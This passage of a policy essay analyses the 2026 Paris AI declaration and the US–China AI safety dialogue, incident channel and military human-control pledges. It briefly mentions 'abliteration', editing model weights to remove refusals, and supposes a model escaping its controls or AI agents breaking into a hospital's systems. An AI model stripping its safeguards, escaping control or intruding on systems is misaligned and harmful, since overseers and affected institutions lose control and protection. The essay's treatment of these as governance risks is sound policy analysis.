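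Patell and Guest are more optimistic about realistic cases, in which the rival isn't sure whether dominance is possible, whether the United States will achieve it, or whether the United States would abuse it. The rival then needs only enough reassurance to decide that a war isn't worth the risk, and several imperfect measures together might provide it. They classify private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but think regular diplomacy is useful because it shows each side how the other interprets its conduct and lets them negotiate stronger measures.

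Research has found that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing may therefore read an American company's safety pledge as partly a statement about Washington's intentions, even if the government was not involved.

### The Paris declaration

The states that adopted the Paris declaration of November 2026 are mostly friendly with one another. Government.nl lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Early reports had a shorter list. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which isn't on the Dutch government's page. BetaKit reported that the declaration was still open to new endorsements.

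The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the declaration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, so the United States chose not to sign. But its refusal is weak evidence against the text, because President Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would probably have refused a better declaration too. China's absence casts doubt on claims that its signature on the 2025 Paris text proved common ground. Its reasons aren't public, though, and it may have objected to the host or the other signatories rather than the content.

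Google's and Meta's absence is more informative than Washington's, because three other large American developers, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, did sign. Google and Meta had both signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they don't reject all voluntary pledges. They may have disliked the promise to build shutdown mechanisms, or wanted to stay close to an administration that wasn't signing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes an essay that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published thirteen days after the Paris meeting, warning that humanity might lose control of far more intelligent machines. His warning may be sincere, but it didn't commit Meta to anything.

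The signatures of competing companies are more interesting, particularly on the subject of open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly keep the weights of their best models private, while Hugging Face hosts models for anyone to download and Mistral releases many of its own. In the declaration, developers recognise the benefits of open-weight development but also acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration" (editing the weights so that the model stops refusing requests).

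Acknowledging the risk went slightly against Hugging Face's interests, since critics of open models can quote it. Anthropic and OpenAI lost nothing by acknowledging the risk, but they conceded that models competing with theirs have benefits. Agreement between these companies is good evidence that the risk is real. But the text leaves open what anyone should do about it, which is probably why they could all sign.

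Other passages are similarly loose where the signatories' interests might conflict. Governments and companies promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and a shared repository. Outsiders will be able to check this. The signatories also commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but the text is vaguer about serious incidents, where they recognise the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments also promise safe channels for whistleblowers. No inspectors will check whether any of this happens, so the signatures resemble those of 1972 more than those of 1987, although the signatories have less reason to cheat one another than the superpowers did.

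### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are the rivals whose agreement would matter most. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If so, even a government that didn't care about safety would have a reason to attend.

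On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and Chinese governments to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent had kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing hadn't yet said whether it accepted. Within days Trump and President Xi Jinping announced an incident channel and a continuing dialogue. Leaving out chip controls, where China had most to gain, probably made agreement easier, but it also makes the agreement weaker evidence of how much either side would give up for safety.

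The two governments described what they had agreed differently, and they did so again after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | China–US AI dialogue |
| Where they belong | A new dialogue, to meet by November | Part of the existing trade consultations |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

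The American name for the talks, the "super intelligence" dialogue, comes from the White House, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But China's Commerce Ministry had used "artificial intelligence" and placed the talks under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese press kept that term after the summit, as in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("China–US artificial intelligence dialogue, what should be discussed next", 2026).

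The name hardly matters in itself, but it was the easiest part of the agreement to check. If the two governments described it differently, perhaps because each was talking to its own public, we should be cautious about either side's account of the parts that are harder to check.

Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA noted that no written statement after the meeting included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), called for human control of AI in general and didn't mention military decisions. In November 2024, by contrast, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision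 to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published summaries.

The new understanding also requires little so far, since few generals want a machine to start a war on its own. It is harder to settle how much a commander may rely on a machine's recommendation when he has a minute to decide. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to depend on machines.

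China kept talking despite new friction. In mid-November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, and the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. China objected to exclusive groupings but went ahead with the summit. This is some evidence that it wants the talks, though not necessarily for safety. A trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), which gave China good reason to keep relations calm until then.

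Progress after September was slow. Bessent said before the summit that the two sides would use it to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. But VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the incident channel wasn't yet operational and that the governments were still relying on direct contact between senior officials. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said that both governments had confirmed a second round of the dialogue for 27 November. In December, however, the Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear. It said that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the talks, didn't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the issue in Shenzhen.

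An incident channel could work without inspectors in some cases, as the naval agreement did. If an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese hospital's computers, the hospital may notice, so the United States has a reason to warn China first. But if a model escapes its controls and the developer stops it inside the laboratory, the other government will probably never find out unless someone tells it.

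Gong proposed that the two governments put the channel into practice by aligning their definitions of an AI accident and deciding which accidents they must report. These commitments would be modest, but each side would know what it had promised and could object if it learned that the other had failed to report an accident.
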